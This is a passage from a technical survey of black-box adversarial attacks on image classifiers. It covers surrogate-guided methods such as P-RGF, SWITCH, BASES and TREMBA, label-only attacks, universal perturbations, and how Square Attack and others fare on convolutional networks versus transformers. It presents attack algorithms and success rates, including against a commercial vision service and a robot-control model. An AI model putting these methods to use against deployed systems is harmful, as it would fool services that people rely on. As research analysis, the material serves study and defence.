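An attacker who holds a surrogate model can compute its gradient exactly, without querying the target. This gradient differs from the target's, but networks that learn the same task often respond to similar changes. In *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Ma, Cheng and colleagues (2020) measured how similar the gradients were on CIFAR-10, with a wide residual network called WRN-28 as the target. During untargeted attacks, the gradients of eight surrogates had average cosines of 0.11 to 0.24 with the target's gradient. For images of 3,072 numbers, an estimate from random directions needs roughly 36 to 170 directions to match those cosines.

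### Plain transfer

Success rates vary widely for plain transfer attacks, which don't use the target's outputs. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) built adversarial examples on a ResNet-50 surrogate and averaged 86.5% success on four transformer-based targets. In *ARMOR* (2026), three standard transfer attacks nearly always fooled the surrogate, but less than 20% of those successes carried over to an unseen vision transformer. ARMOR's own method, which uses AI agents to choose and adjust attacks, reached 39.6%. Success depends on the surrogate as well as the attack method. *Latent Transfer Attack* averaged 98.4% over all its targets when VGG16 replaced ResNet-50, perhaps because VGG networks learn simpler and more generic features.

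Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, give a geometric explanation for why attacks transfer between networks. Adversarial examples fill connected regions that extend in many directions, about 25 according to earlier work. Two networks' regions are more likely to overlap when they extend in more directions, and similar networks should overlap more. Cox and Bunzel score similarity from 0 to 1 by comparing the networks' internal activations on the same inputs, and most convolutional architectures score between 0.32 and 0.57. They consider it infeasible to map every overlap, so they recommend testing a model with both similar and dissimilar surrogates. A model's owner can choose surrogates this way, but an outside attacker can't see the model's activations and has to guess which surrogates are similar.

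The same pattern appears outside image classification. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) used image patches to attack a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. The robot completed only 33% to 41% of its tasks when the patches were built on the model's direct ancestor, and 44% to 45% when they were built on a surrogate that shared just the language component. Patches built on a more distant surrogate had little more effect than random patches.

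Plain transfer cannot recover when the surrogate's gradient points in a useless direction. Ma and colleagues tested a baseline that always follows the gradient of a ResNet-110. It fooled WRN-28 on 80.5% of CIFAR-10 images but PyramidNet-272, a much deeper network, on only 39.8%. In targeted attacks, the figures were 53.2% and 14.8%.

### Mixing a surrogate's gradient with random probes

Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, used the surrogate to aim the random probes of a gradient estimator. In their attack, P-RGF (prior-guided random gradient-free), each probe direction is

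$$u = \sqrt{\lambda}\,v + \sqrt{1-\lambda}\,w,$$

where $v$ is the surrogate's gradient scaled to length one and $w$ is a random direction of length one, perpendicular to $v$. The attack estimates the target's gradient from $q$ such directions much as NES does, except that it uses one query per direction and compares each result with the loss at the current image.

The setting $\lambda$ is the share of each probe's squared length that lies along the surrogate's gradient. Its best value depends on $\alpha$, the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. Cheng and colleagues derived

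$$\lambda^* = \frac{(1-\alpha^2)\big(\alpha^2(d+2q-2)-1\big)}{2\alpha^2dq-\alpha^4d(d+2q-2)-1}$$

for intermediate values of $\alpha$. If $\alpha^2$ is at most $1/(d+2q-2)$, the best $\lambda$ is zero and the attack ignores the surrogate. If $\alpha^2$ is at least $(2q-1)/(d+2q-2)$, it is one, and the attack follows the surrogate without sending any probes. For a 224-pixel image and 50 probes, the formula gives these values:

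| Cosine $\alpha$ | Best $\lambda$ |
|---|---|
| 0.0025 or less | 0 |
| 0.010 | 0.011 |
| 0.020 | 0.025 |
| 0.025 | 0.17 |
| 0.026 or more | 1 |

The attack relies entirely on the surrogate's gradient once its cosine similarity to the true gradient reaches 0.026, because 50 random probes on such an image give an estimate with a similarity of only 0.018.

The attacker doesn't know $\alpha$ but can estimate it with few queries. One query gives the slope along $v$, and ten random probes give the approximate length of the target's gradient. Dividing the slope by the length gives $\alpha$. Cheng and colleagues re-estimated the length every ten steps. They found that the surrogate's gradient was useful at first but became less so as the attack went on, so $\lambda$ had to shrink.

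The P-RGF tests used ImageNet, with a ResNet-152 as the surrogate, an $l_2$ limit of $\sqrt{0.001d}$ and up to 10,000 queries. The table gives the average number of queries per successful attack. Every version succeeded on at least 97.7% of images. "Coarse" means that the random part of each probe varied only on a 50 by 50 grid.

| Target | Random probes | P-RGF | Random, coarse | P-RGF, coarse |
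|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 1,309 | 745 | 910 | 649 |
| VGG-16 | 749 | 331 | 372 | 250 |
| ResNet-50 | 673 | 265 | 429 | 232 |

The surrogate cut queries by 61% on ResNet-50, the model most similar to it, and by 43% on Inception v3. On VGG-16, the coarse grid alone saved nearly as many queries as the surrogate, without a second model. Choosing $\lambda$ well was essential, because with $\lambda$ fixed at 0.5, P-RGF used almost as many queries as plain random probes on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 and succeeded slightly less often.

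### Reversing the surrogate's direction

Ma and colleagues used the target's loss to check the surrogate at every step. Their attack, SWITCH, works as follows:

1. Take a step along the surrogate's direction and query the target. Keep the step if the loss improves.
2. Otherwise, try a step in the opposite direction and keep that if the loss improves.
3. If both fail, take the less harmful of the two. A second version instead estimates the target's gradient from about 50 random probes and follows the estimate.

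Reversing direction makes sense because a loss is nearly linear over a short distance, so if it gets worse in one direction, it should improve in the opposite one. SWITCH tried a reversal in 50% to 62% of the steps in untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and in 73% to 84% of the steps in targeted ones. In the untargeted attacks, 60% to 92% of the reversals improved the loss.

The next table shows untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with an $l_2$ radius of 1. ResNet-110 was the surrogate, and the averages cover successful attacks only.

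| Attack | PyramidNet-272 success | Average queries | WRN-28 success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the surrogate | 39.8% | 152 | 80.5% | 39 |
| SWITCH | 90.0% | 490 | 97.3% | 139 |
| SWITCH with random probes | 100% | 555 | 99.4% | 638 |
| Random probes only | 100% | 1,173 | 99.4% | 1,622 |
| Square Attack | 99.8% | 767 | 96.6% | 866 |

SWITCH doesn't always outperform Square Attack. Under an $l_\infty$ limit of 8/255 on PyramidNet-272, SWITCH with random probes succeeded on 92.8% of images, with an average of 525 queries. Square Attack, which uses no surrogate, succeeded on all of them with an average of 332.

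### Reweighting an ensemble

An attacker with many surrogates can let the target's answers show which of them to trust. Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, gave each of $N$ surrogates a weight $w_i$ and built a perturbation that minimises the weighted sum of their losses within the radius:

$$\hat{x}(w) = \arg\min_{\hat{x}} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i L_i(\hat{x}).$$

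The attack, called BASES, starts by giving every surrogate equal weight and submits the resulting image. If the image fails, the attack builds two new ones, one with a single weight raised and one with that weight lowered. It queries both, keeps the better one and moves on to the next weight. With 20 surrogates, the search adjusts 20 weights instead of 150,528 input values.

Cai and colleagues ran targeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers with an $l_\infty$ radius of 16/255. BASES succeeded on 95.9% of images on VGG-19, 99.4% on DenseNet-121 and 99.7% on ResNeXt-50, using two or three queries on average. On VGG-19, the first query, made before the ensemble received any feedback, succeeded on 54% of images, and reweighting raised this to 96% within 50 queries. The ensemble contained close relatives of every target, including VGG-13, two other DenseNets and ResNeXt-101.

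For a label-only test, Cai and colleagues recorded the sequence of images that BASES produced while attacking VGG-19, then submitted them in order to six other networks. Nearly all the attacks succeeded on five of the networks, but success on ViT-L-16, a more distant vision transformer, rose only from 18% to 63%. Only one of the 20 surrogates was a vision transformer. BASES weighted the surrogates using VGG-19's answers, so the test doesn't show how well it would do with feedback from ViT-L-16 itself.

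BASES also worked on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service of unknown design. It changed the top label on 91 of 100 images, with an average of 2.9 queries per image and a perturbation radius of 12/255.

### Searching a learned space

Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding*, trained a network to generate perturbations. An encoder compresses the image into a short code $z$, a decoder turns the code into a perturbation, and a final function keeps the perturbation within the radius. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder until the perturbations fool the surrogates. To attack a new model, TREMBA (transferable embedding-based black-box attack) starts from the image's code and runs NES on the code instead of the pixels, so every query tests a plausible adversarial pattern. When the target class was "tench", a fish, the perturbations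 contained patterns resembling scales.

Huang and Zhang trained the generator on four surrogates and attacked four other networks, with "tench" as the target class and an $l_\infty$ radius of 0.031. They adjusted the query averages to penalise attacks with lower success rates.

| Target | NES success | NES queries | TREMBA success | TREMBA queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 94.9% | 12,283 | 98.5% | 853 |
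| ResNet-34 | 93.9% | 14,418 | 96.4% | 1,206 |
| DenseNet-121 | 95.7% | 12,538 | 98.5% | 1,124 |
| MobileNet v2 | 97.8% | 10,276 | 99.2% | 1,210 |

Compressing the search space isn't enough by itself. AutoZOOM, an older attack, also searches a compressed space, but it learns that space by reconstructing ordinary images, without a surrogate model. It succeeded on only 26% to 32% of images in the same test.

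### Surrogates for label-only attacks

Surrogates can also speed up methods such as Sign-OPT, which search for the shortest ray to the decision boundary. In *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) first find the surrogate's boundary along the current direction $\theta$, without querying the target. They prove that the gradient of the surrogate's margin loss at that point is proportional to the gradient of its boundary distance, so the loss gradient gives a direction $p$ in which to tilt the ray.

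Their attack, Prior-OPT, combines many random directions into a single direction $r$, using one query for each sign, as Sign-OPT does. It then measures how the target's boundary distance $g$ changes along both $p$ and $r$:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{g(\theta+hp)-g(\theta)}{h}\,p + \frac{g(\theta+hr)-g(\theta)}{h}\,r.$$

Measuring each distance takes a binary search, but the attack measures only a few distances per step. A surrogate whose gradient points the wrong way gets a small or negative weight. In a simpler version, Prior-Sign-OPT, the surrogate has no more influence than any single random direction. With 50 directions, even a perfect surrogate would give an estimate whose cosine similarity with the true gradient is only about 0.14.

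In theory, almost any surrogate should help Prior-OPT, because a cosine of about 0.002 is enough to improve the estimate on a 224-pixel image. The table gives mean Euclidean distances after 10,000 queries in untargeted attacks. The first surrogate was ResNet-50. The second was ConViT, a transformer with some convolutional features, for every target except ResNet-101.

| Target | No surrogate (Sign-OPT) | One surrogate | Two | Five |
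|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 4.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Swin Transformer | 9.9 | 9.6 | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| GC ViT | 7.2 | 5.9 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| ViT | 4.6 | 5.2 | 3.6 | not reported |

Borrowing from ResNet-50 more than halved the distance on ResNet-101 but hardly helped on Swin. On ViT it helped at first, with a distance of 42.8 after 1,000 queries compared with 51.1 for Sign-OPT, but the advantage had gone by 5,000 queries and the final result was worse. The theory compares estimates that use the same number of directions and leaves out the extra binary searches, which may be why it is too optimistic here.

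### One pattern for many images

With a universal perturbation, an attacker reuses the result of an attack as well as the method. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues build one from a set of training images and a network whose weights they have. The algorithm starts with a blank pattern $v$ and goes through the images one at a time. If $v$ already changes an image's label, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise, it finds the smallest extra change that pushes the image across the decision boundary, adds that change to $v$, and shrinks the result to fit the radius. It repeats the pass until $v$ fools enough of the images.

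The patterns, computed from 10,000 training images with an $l_\infty$ radius of 10/255, changed the labels of 78% to 94% of new images on the six networks they came from. A pattern computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per ImageNet class, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images.

A single pattern, called a universal perturbation, can fool a network on many images because the directions from images to their nearest decision boundaries tend to be related. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest adversarial change for each of many images on CaffeNet, an early convolutional network, and found that most of these changes lay close to a low-dimensional subspace. A random vector from such a subspace, with 100 dimensions, fooled the network on 38% of other images, compared with 10% for an ordinary random vector of the same length and 85% for the universal perturbation.

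This explains why a pattern works across images on one network. For it to work on a second network, the two must share some of those directions. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (Co, de Maupeou and colleagues, 2018) suggests that networks share them because they learn from the same photographs, with similar training algorithms and convolutional layers. Their first layers typically learn to detect stripes and blobs of colour, which a repeating pattern can disrupt anywhere in the image. That account is plausible for convolutional networks but gives less reason to expect the same patterns to work on transformers.

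### Generating the pattern from a formula

Co and colleagues generated their patterns without a surrogate model, using Perlin noise, a standard way to draw textures such as clouds or marble in computer graphics. Perlin noise smoothly blends random values on a grid. Their version has four parameters: two wavelengths, the number of layers of detail, and the frequency of a sine wave that turns the noise into bands. The attacker limits the pattern to the perturbation radius and adds it to the image.

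They generated 1,000 Perlin patterns and tested them on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with an $l_\infty$ radius of 16/255. The table shows error rates for one particularly effective pattern and for the best pattern chosen for each image.

| Network | Unaltered images | One pattern for all | Best of 1,000 for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 29.4% | 86.7% | 98.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 77.4% | 96.3% |
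| Inception v3 | 22.3% | 73.2% | 93.6% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 20.1% | 58.2% | 87.0% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 20.1% | 45.9% | 79.4% |

These figures include images that the network already got wrong, so they aren't attack success rates. Among images classified correctly before the attack, the single pattern fooled VGG-19 on at least 81% and the adversarially trained network on at least 32%. Fitting the pattern to each image raised those minimums to 97% and 74%. Using a single pattern therefore weakened the attack more on the adversarially trained network, which was harder to fool.

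Co and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation to fit a pattern without trying all 1,000. This method builds a statistical model of how the four parameters affect the result and uses it to choose the next query. Successful attacks took fewer than ten queries on average. They describe this as a 100-fold improvement on earlier attacks, but the radius is larger than the usual 0.05, and many patterns work without tuning. On Inception v3, half of the Perlin patterns produced an error rate of at least 57.7%. The attack also can't produce most of the perturbations that Square Attack can, because it has only four parameters to adjust.

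### When queries can correct a poor surrogate

An attack that borrows from a surrogate model is less suited to being a universal procedure than NES or Square Attack, because its results depend on how closely the surrogate matches the target. Querying the target can compensate for a poor surrogate if the attack can abandon the surrogate's direction and has enough queries left to find another.

When Ma and colleagues tested SWITCH on WRN-28 with a random vector in place of the surrogate's gradient at every step, the attack still succeeded on 81.8% of images. Successful attacks averaged 751 queries, compared with 48 to 147 with real surrogates. Extra queries can thus make up for much of the missing information, but the attack then needs nearly as many as one with no surrogate. Surrogates whose gradients were closer to the target's generally needed fewer queries, although DenseNet-190 needed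 the fewest and its gradient was only the fourth closest.

The correction can also fail when the attack keeps testing the surrogate. On MNIST, Huang and Zhang found that P-RGF succeeded on 68.5% of images against a small convolutional network, while NES, which uses no surrogate, succeeded on 97.9%. The surrogate had the same architecture as the target but different weights. P-RGF should have ignored an unhelpful gradient, so its estimate of $\alpha$ or its theory may have failed, but Huang and Zhang don't identify the cause.

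BASES and TREMBA have less room for correction because BASES can only submit images that some weighting of its surrogates produces, and TREMBA can only submit patterns that its decoder can generate. If none of these fools the target, more queries won't help. Cai and colleagues list the need for a diverse ensemble as a limitation of BASES, which struggled with only four surrogates.

Query counts also leave out the work done beforehand. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) notes that many such query attacks depend on a surrogate that transfers well or on additional training. BASES used publicly available classifiers, but other tasks may not have 20 suitable models. It also took about 18 seconds on a graphics card to build each query. TREMBA's generator trained on 49,000 ImageNet images, and a targeted attack needs a separate generator for each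 target class. The generator saved roughly 11,000 queries per image on VGG-19 compared with NES, so the training may be worthwhile for an attacker who wants thousands of photographs labelled "tench", but is hardly worthwhile for a single photograph.

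## How one procedure fares on different architectures

The simplest way to check whether an attack works across architectures is to run it with the same settings on several networks. Andriushchenko and colleagues did this with Square Attack on three undefended ImageNet networks, allowing an $l_\infty$ radius of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries for each of 1,000 images. The table compares Square Attack with SignHunter, which flips blocks of signs, and Bandits, which estimates gradients. The average query counts include only successful attacks.

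| Network | Square Attack failures | Average queries | SignHunter failures | Average queries | Bandits failures | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.3% | 197 | 1.0% | 471 | 3.4% | 957 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 73 | 0.1% | 129 | 1.4% | 727 |
| VGG-16 | 0.0% | 31 | 0.3% | 95 | 2.0% | 394 |

Square Attack almost always succeeds, since a failure rate of 0.3% amounts to two or three images. The number of queries it needs varies much more, and is over six times as high on Inception v3 as on VGG-16. All three attacks need the most queries on Inception v3 and the fewest on VGG-16, so the networks themselves probably differ in how hard they are to attack. The size of the gap depends on the attack, however, and is fivefold for SignHunter but only 2.4-fold for Bandits.

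Wang (2022), in *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*, largely reproduced these figures for Square Attack. On the same three architectures, the attack averaged 217, 78 and 31 queries and failed only on Inception v3. Wang also tested other schedules for shrinking the squares. One raised the average number of queries by 25% on Inception v3, 18% on ResNet-50 and 5% on VGG-16, while another changed it by less than 10% on each network. An attacker who keeps the original schedule for every network therefore seems to lose little. Wang's results for Bandits are less useful as a check because the three failure rates are identical to those that Ilyas and colleagues published, but with Inception v3 and VGG-16 swapped, which suggests a copying error.

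Square Attack's success carries over less well between architectures under an $l_2$ limit of 5. It failed on 7.1% of images on Inception v3, 0.7% on ResNet-50 and 0.8% on VGG-16, and averaged 1,100, 616 and 377 queries respectively. Much of the gap in query counts comes from difficult images, since the averages were 352, 287 and 217 on images where Bandits and SimBA also succeeded. Image size may also matter, because Inception v3 normally takes images 299 pixels wide and the other two take 224. Enlarging a perturbation from 224 to 299 pixels increases its Euclidean length by a third, so the same limit is tighter on the larger image.

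### Squares and stripes on a transformer

Those three networks are all convolutional, and the reasoning behind the attack's filter-filling squares and starting stripes is also based on convolutions. Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, tested the attack on a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, and on Inception v3. They attacked 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images with an $l_\infty$ radius of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries.

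Their own attack, RIBA, is a useful comparison because its starting point wasn't designed for convolution. It begins with five random perturbations and uses the results of its queries so far to train a small network that predicts the loss of any perturbation. Between queries, it uses these predictions to adjust the distribution it draws the next perturbation from.

| Attack | Inception v3 success | Average queries | Median | ViT-B/16 success | Average queries | Median |
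|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 84.8% | 1,567 | 1,021 | 80.4% | 1,154 | 690 |
| Square Attack | 99.6% | 221 | 31 | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |
| RIBA | 99.2% | 239 | 66 | 100% | 311 | 79 |

Square Attack succeeds as often on the transformer as on Inception v3 and needs slightly fewer queries on average. But its median query count is more than three times as high, while RIBA's rises by only a fifth. Krone and colleagues conclude that the starting stripes don't work well on transformers. This fits the numbers, because a good start mainly helps on easy images, which determine the median, while hard images dominate the average. On ResNet-50, replacing the stripes with random signs had raised the median from 11 to 26 queries. But Krone and colleagues didn't try a different starting point on ViT-B/16, so the evidence is indirect.

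The squares seem to keep their advantage, and the structure of the transformer suggests one reason. ViT-B/16 cuts a 224-pixel image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and applies the same filters to each, which is a convolution whose filters move 16 pixels at a time. The attack starts with squares 50 pixels wide, which always cover at least four whole patches. A 25-pixel square covers a whole patch in about 37% of its possible positions, an 18-pixel square in about 3%, and a 13-pixel square never does. The argument about filling filters therefore applies to the early squares but not the later ones. By the time Square Attack reaches 18 pixels, after 200 queries, it has fooled ViT-B/16 on more than half of the images. After that, the similarity of gradients at neighbouring pixels, which also favours squares, may matter more.

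Results are similar at a smaller radius, but they also depend considerably on the loss. In *Opportunistic Target Selection*, Tariolle and Yger (2026) attacked 100 images on each of five networks with an $l_\infty$ radius of 8/255, or about 0.031. They allowed 10,000 steps for Square Attack and SimBA and 5,000 for Bandits. For this test, they replaced Square Attack's margin loss with cross-entropy, which lowers the probability of the correct class without favouring any particular other class.

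| Network | Square Attack, cross-entropy | SimBA | Bandits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 100% | 77% | 47% |
| ResNet-18 | 100% | 85% | 37% |
| VGG-16 | 100% | 84% | 49% |
| ResNet-50 | 81% | 43% | 25% |
| ViT-B/16 | 100% | 46% | 28% |

ResNet-50, a convolutional network, is the hardest network here for every attack. In a longer test with up to 15,000 steps, Square Attack succeeded on 85.0% of ResNet-50 images with cross-entropy loss and on 98.7% with its usual margin loss. Most of ResNet-50's apparent resistance to Square Attack therefore came from the choice of loss. The weights may also matter, since torchvision, which supplied the models, offers two sets of ResNet-50 weights trained with different recipes.

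Tariolle and Yger attribute the failures to what they call class drift. As the probability of the correct class falls, the freed probability spreads over the 999 other classes, and successive steps favour different ones. They tested this by letting the attack run briefly and then making it target whichever wrong class had the highest probability. On ResNet-50, this raised the success rate from 81% to 94% for Square Attack and from 43% to 70% for SimBA. Targeting a random wrong class instead reduced the rates to 53% and 14%. Targeting the most probable wrong class made little difference on AlexNet or VGG-16, so an evaluation limited to those two would not have revealed the problem.

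### Search difficulty and distance to the boundary

Other attacks do work less well on transformers. *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (Benz, Ham and colleagues, 2021) tested Bandits and the label-only Boundary Attack on several architectures, using 100 images per test. MLP-Mixer cuts an image into patches like a vision transformer but combines them with fully connected layers instead of attention. Bandits was limited to an $l_2$ radius of 5 and 10,000 queries. The last column gives the Euclidean length of Boundary Attack's perturbations.

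| Network | Bandits success | Average queries | Boundary Attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 98% | 861 | 1.47 |
| ResNet-50 | 94% | 743 | 1.74 |
| ResNet-50, extra training data | 85% | 893 | 1.85 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 41% | 1,748 | 1.97 |
| Mixer-L/16 | 87% | 1,697 | 1.95 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91% | 1,307 | 3.98 |
| ViT-L/16 | 81% | 2,558 | 7.41 |

Boundary Attack's perturbations were 2.3 times as long on ViT-B/16 as on ResNet-50. With the white-box Carlini and Wagner attack, they were only 26% longer (0.468 versus 0.371). Adversarial images therefore exist nearly as close to the original on the transformer, but Boundary Attack is less effective at finding them. Similarly, Bandits failed on 59% of images on Mixer-B/16, although Boundary Attack found perturbations well within the radius that Bandits was allowed. A low success rate for one black-box attack is thus weak evidence that an architecture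 is robust.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Decision-based Black-box Attack Against Vision Transformers via Patch-wise Adversarial Removal*, suggest why Boundary Attack struggles. They started with a noisy, misclassified image and measured how much noise they could remove from each patch before a small vision transformer recovered the correct label. Many patches could lose all their noise, but others could lose hardly any. Boundary Attack shrinks the noise in every patch at once, so its proposals fail because of the few sensitive patches, and the unnecessary noise elsewhere remains.

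The PAR attack removes noise one patch at a time. It starts with the noisiest patch and keeps each removal only if the image is still misclassified. Once it has tried every patch, it halves the patch size and starts again. The attacker doesn't need to know the target's patch size. When PAR supplied the starting image for attacks on the transformer ViT-S/16, the median final distance fell from 16.4 to 3.6 for HopSkipJump and from 8.0 to 3.5 for Boundary Attack, with the same total number of queries.

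PAR helped on convolutional networks too, so uneven sensitivity isn't unique to transformers. On Inception v3, it reduced HopSkipJump's median from 3.5 to 1.4. With PAR, the median for SurFree, another label-only attack, stayed at 0.63 on Inception v3 but fell from 3.0 to 2.2 on ViT-S/16. The difference may reflect the architecture, although Shi and colleagues used different datasets for the two networks. Their results support an attack that finds which regions matter on each target, which is a better basis for a universal procedure than a pattern designed for one type of network.

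### The largest common test

These comparisons each cover a few attacks, under different conditions. The May 2025 version of *BlackboxBench* implements 29 query-based and 30 transfer-based attacks in one codebase. Zheng and colleagues count 14,950 evaluations, each of one attack against one target model on one dataset, with one goal and one norm. They comprise 13,332 evaluations of transfer attacks, 988 of score-based attacks and 630 of decision-based attacks.

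The benchmark tests targeted and untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The query-based tests allow perturbations of up to 0.03 under the $l_\infty$ norm or 3 under the $l_2$ norm, with up to 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones. The ImageNet tests use 1,000 images, one from each class. Zheng and colleagues repeated the comparison with five random sets of that size, and the ranking of the attacks stayed the same. They took each attack's settings from its original paper where they could and searched for suitable values otherwise.

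Attacks that combine queries with surrogate models rank highest. MCG leads the score-based attacks, closely followed by P-RGF, which mixes a surrogate's gradient with random probes. CISA, which also uses a surrogate, leads the decision-based attacks. Among attacks without surrogates, Square Attack is the best random search on scores, SignHunter is the best gradient estimator, and RayS is the best random search on labels. The strongest untargeted transfer attack is SIA, which applies many different transformations to an image before computing the surrogate's gradient. The strongest targeted one is Bayesian Attack, which generates variants of the surrogate. As a group, the transfer attacks that fine-tune the surrogate do best.

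This published ranking uses ResNet-50 as the target of the query attacks and as the main surrogate for the transfer attacks. It shows which methods work well on a familiar convolutional network, but it may overstate how well methods that use surrogates work. In the label-only attacks of Ma, Xu and colleagues, for example, a ResNet-50 surrogate helped greatly on ResNet-101 but hardly at all on Swin Transformer.

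### Which architectures cost more to attack

Zheng and colleagues also compared five ImageNet targets under untargeted $l_\infty$ attacks, dividing each attack's average number of queries by its success rate. Most attacks had higher ratios on ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T, a recent convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers, than on ResNet-50 and VGG-19. For some attacks, including Bandits and Sign-OPT, the ratio on Inception v3 was as high as on the two newer networks, or higher. The targets with the highest ratios therefore include both convolutional networks and a transformer.

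The ratio understates the cost of failure, because the query average covers successful attacks only. Suppose an attack succeeds on half of the images with an average of 500 queries and uses all 10,000 on the rest. The ratio is $500/0.5 = 1{,}000$. For every success, however, the attacker also pays for one failure, so the real cost per success is 10,500 queries. In general, with average $A$, success rate $s$ and budget $B$, it is

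$$A + B\,\frac{1-s}{s}.$$

The ratio is a reasonable guide when nearly every attack succeeds, but it can badly understate the difference between two networks when many attacks fail.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the differences to the shape of the decision boundaries. They plotted the plane through three random ImageNet images and coloured each point by the class that the network predicts there. On ResNet-50 and VGG-19, the plane breaks up into many small regions. On Inception v3, ConvNeXt and ViT-B/16, the regions are larger and more continuous, so an attacker might have to move further to leave the correct one. In similar plots for ResNet-50, images that are hard to attack lie further from the boundaries than easy ones.

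This explanation is plausible, but the pictures are weak evidence for it. Each shows a two-dimensional plane in an image space of 150,528 dimensions. If the plane's directions were random, its best direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.004 with the gradient, so the plane could easily miss a nearby adversarial image. The pictures also cover the distance between photographs, which is much greater than an attack's perturbation radius. A better test would measure the distance to the boundary in the directions that attacks find. The white-box distances from Benz and colleagues are closer to such a test, and they differ much less between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 than the black-box results do.

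The five networks also differ in accuracy. VGG-19 classifies 74.2% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly, ResNet-50 76.1%, Inception v3 77.3% and ViT-B/16 81.1%. For ConvNeXt, the accuracy table gives 83.6%, but the model listed is ConvNeXt-S, a larger version than the one named in the comparison. ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt, usually the hardest to attack, are also the most accurate. Newer models generally use newer training methods too, so the comparison can't separate the effect of architecture from those of accuracy and training.

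Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, controlled for some of these differences. They trained ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, DeiT-S, for the same number of passes through ImageNet. The networks had similar numbers of parameters and almost the same accuracy, 76.9% and 76.8%. Under AutoAttack, which combines Square Attack with three white-box attacks, ResNet-50 still classified 17.8% of images correctly at a radius of 0.001, and DeiT-S 22.1%. At 4/255, which is well below the radius that most black-box tests use, neither network classified any images correctly.

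Bai and colleagues also measured the effect of training, using an attack that pastes textured patches over up to 10% of the image. Under this attack, ResNet-50 kept 19.7% accuracy and the transformer DeiT-S kept 47.7%. DeiT-S had been trained on photographs altered in several ways, such as by pasting part of one into another. When they trained ResNet-50 with two of these methods, its accuracy under attack rose to 52.4%, above that of DeiT-S. Visible patches are a different threat from small changes across the whole image, but the experiment shows that a difference caused by training alone can look like one caused by architecture.

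### Transfer between families

For transfer attacks, similarity between surrogate and target matters more than how hard the target is to fool. Benz and colleagues built adversarial examples on four ResNets and two vision transformers, among other models, with an $l_\infty$ radius of 16/255. Examples from one ResNet fooled another 49% to 85% of the time but fooled the transformers only 14% to 18% of the time. Examples from the transformers fooled the ResNets 21% to 41% of the time. This looks like a divide between convolution and attention, although ResNets were the only convolutional networks tested.

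Zheng and colleagues tested that idea with three models from each of four families: the convolutional ResNet and ConvNeXt, and the attention-based ViT and Swin. They used every model as both surrogate and target, giving 144 pairs, and ran an untargeted attack with an $l_\infty$ radius of 0.03. Every model was vulnerable when the surrogate was an exact copy of it, so the newer designs alone offered no protection. Adversarial examples also transferred substantially between models of the same family.

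Transfer between families varied widely and didn't follow the divide between convolution and attention. Outside their own family, ResNet targets were most vulnerable to examples built on ConvNeXt, which is also convolutional, but transfer was also high between ConvNeXt and Swin, which uses attention. ConvNeXt's designers borrowed from transformers, so shared design choices or training methods may matter more than whether a model uses convolution or attention. An attacker who knows only that the target is "a transformer" therefore can't tell which surrogate to use.

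Zheng and colleagues propose adversarial divergence as an alternative measure of similarity between models. For each model, they estimate the distribution of perturbations that fool it on a given image, then measure how far apart two models' distributions are. Pairs with low divergence generally had high transfer rates. This supports the view that examples transfer when two models share weaknesses, but it doesn't explain why they share them. The measure is also of little use to an attacker in advance, since estimating the target's distribution requires querying the target.

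Training can matter more than architecture here too. When Zheng and colleagues added adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B, adversarial examples rarely transferred between ordinary and adversarially trained models. In one of the attacks, the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B was the best surrogate for the adversarially trained ResNet-50, better than an ordinary ResNet-50.

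## How query budgets are counted and what they buy

Researchers usually summarise a query attack by the share of images on which it succeeds within the query budget and the average number of queries it uses when it succeeds. Both depend on the budget. The table shows this for an invented attack that needs 20, 50, 200, 2,000 and 30,000 queries to succeed on five images.

| Query budget | Success rate | Average over successes | Average with failures counted at the full budget |
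|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 35 | 74 |
| 1,000 | 60% | 90 | 454 |
| 10,000 | 80% | 568 | 2,454 |
| 100,000 | 100% | 6,454 | 6,454 |

Every row uses the same attack, but its average query count over successes rises with the budget because the attack starts to succeed on harder images. An attack that fails on all the hard images therefore gets a misleadingly low average. This survivor bias affects most published comparisons. For example, Andriushchenko and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues both compute their query statistics over successful attacks only.

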